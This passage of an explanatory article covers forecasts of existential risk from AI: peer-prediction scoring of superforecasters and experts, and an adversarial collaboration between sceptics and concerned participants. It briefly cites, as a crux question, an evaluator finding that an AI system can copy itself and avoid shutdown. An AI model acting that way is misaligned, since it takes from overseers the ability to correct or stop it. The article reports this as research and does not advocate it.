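| Superforecasters with top scores (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| AI experts with top scores (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% |

The last row covers only five experts, so one or two different people could have changed the result a lot. The superforecasters also scored better overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have often discussed forecasts together, so they may already have known one another's views.

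This pattern could also arise because people tend to assume that others think like them. Suppose the median estimate of a risk is 1%, and people's guesses about that median are pulled towards their own views. Someone who thinks the risk is 16% guesses 2%, and someone who thinks it is one-sixteenth of 1% guesses 0.5%. Both people's views differ from the median by a factor of 16, but under a squared-error score the more worried person's penalty is four times as large, even if the true risk is 16%.

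Skill at predicting peers is not always correlated with particular views. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), an expert survey about computer systems with subjective experience, tested about 50 correlations between this skill and participants' other answers. Four were significant at the 5% level, compared with the two or three expected by chance, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

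### Adversarial collaboration

Another approach is to ask people who disagree about the risk which events in the next few years would change their minds. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics of existential risk from AI and 11 people who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism. Because the researchers chose people who disagreed strongly, the two groups' medians do not represent superforecasters or experts in general.

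Over eight weeks in spring 2023, the sceptics and the concerned participants discussed the chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to policymakers' and the public's attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

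Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap. Different expectations about AI's abilities probably don't explain it either, since the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

The participants then looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the pair of participants that the researchers used as typical, the answer was expected to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points, or about 5%.

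Measuring the gap in percentage points makes changes on the sceptical side look small. A sceptic who went from 0.12% to 1.2% would have raised their estimate tenfold but closed only about 5% of the gap with someone at 20%. One side also tended to find questions about concrete harms more informative, and the other questions about alignment, much as in McCaslin and colleagues' study.

One highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Relying on peers in this way could reflect trust in their reasoning, but it could also lead members of a group to repeat one another's mistakes.

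The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make human life very bad within the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the median concerned participant. The groups differed mainly on timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

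Questions about that timing may provide better evidence than survival. The concerned participants' 2045 date may mean that they see an even chance of humans no longer running the world by then. If so, and if the sceptics consider this very unlikely, a world still run by humans in 2045 would favour the sceptics' view of the timing by a factor of nearly two. Survival to 2100 would favour the sceptics' final risk estimate over the concerned group's by a factor of only 1.25.
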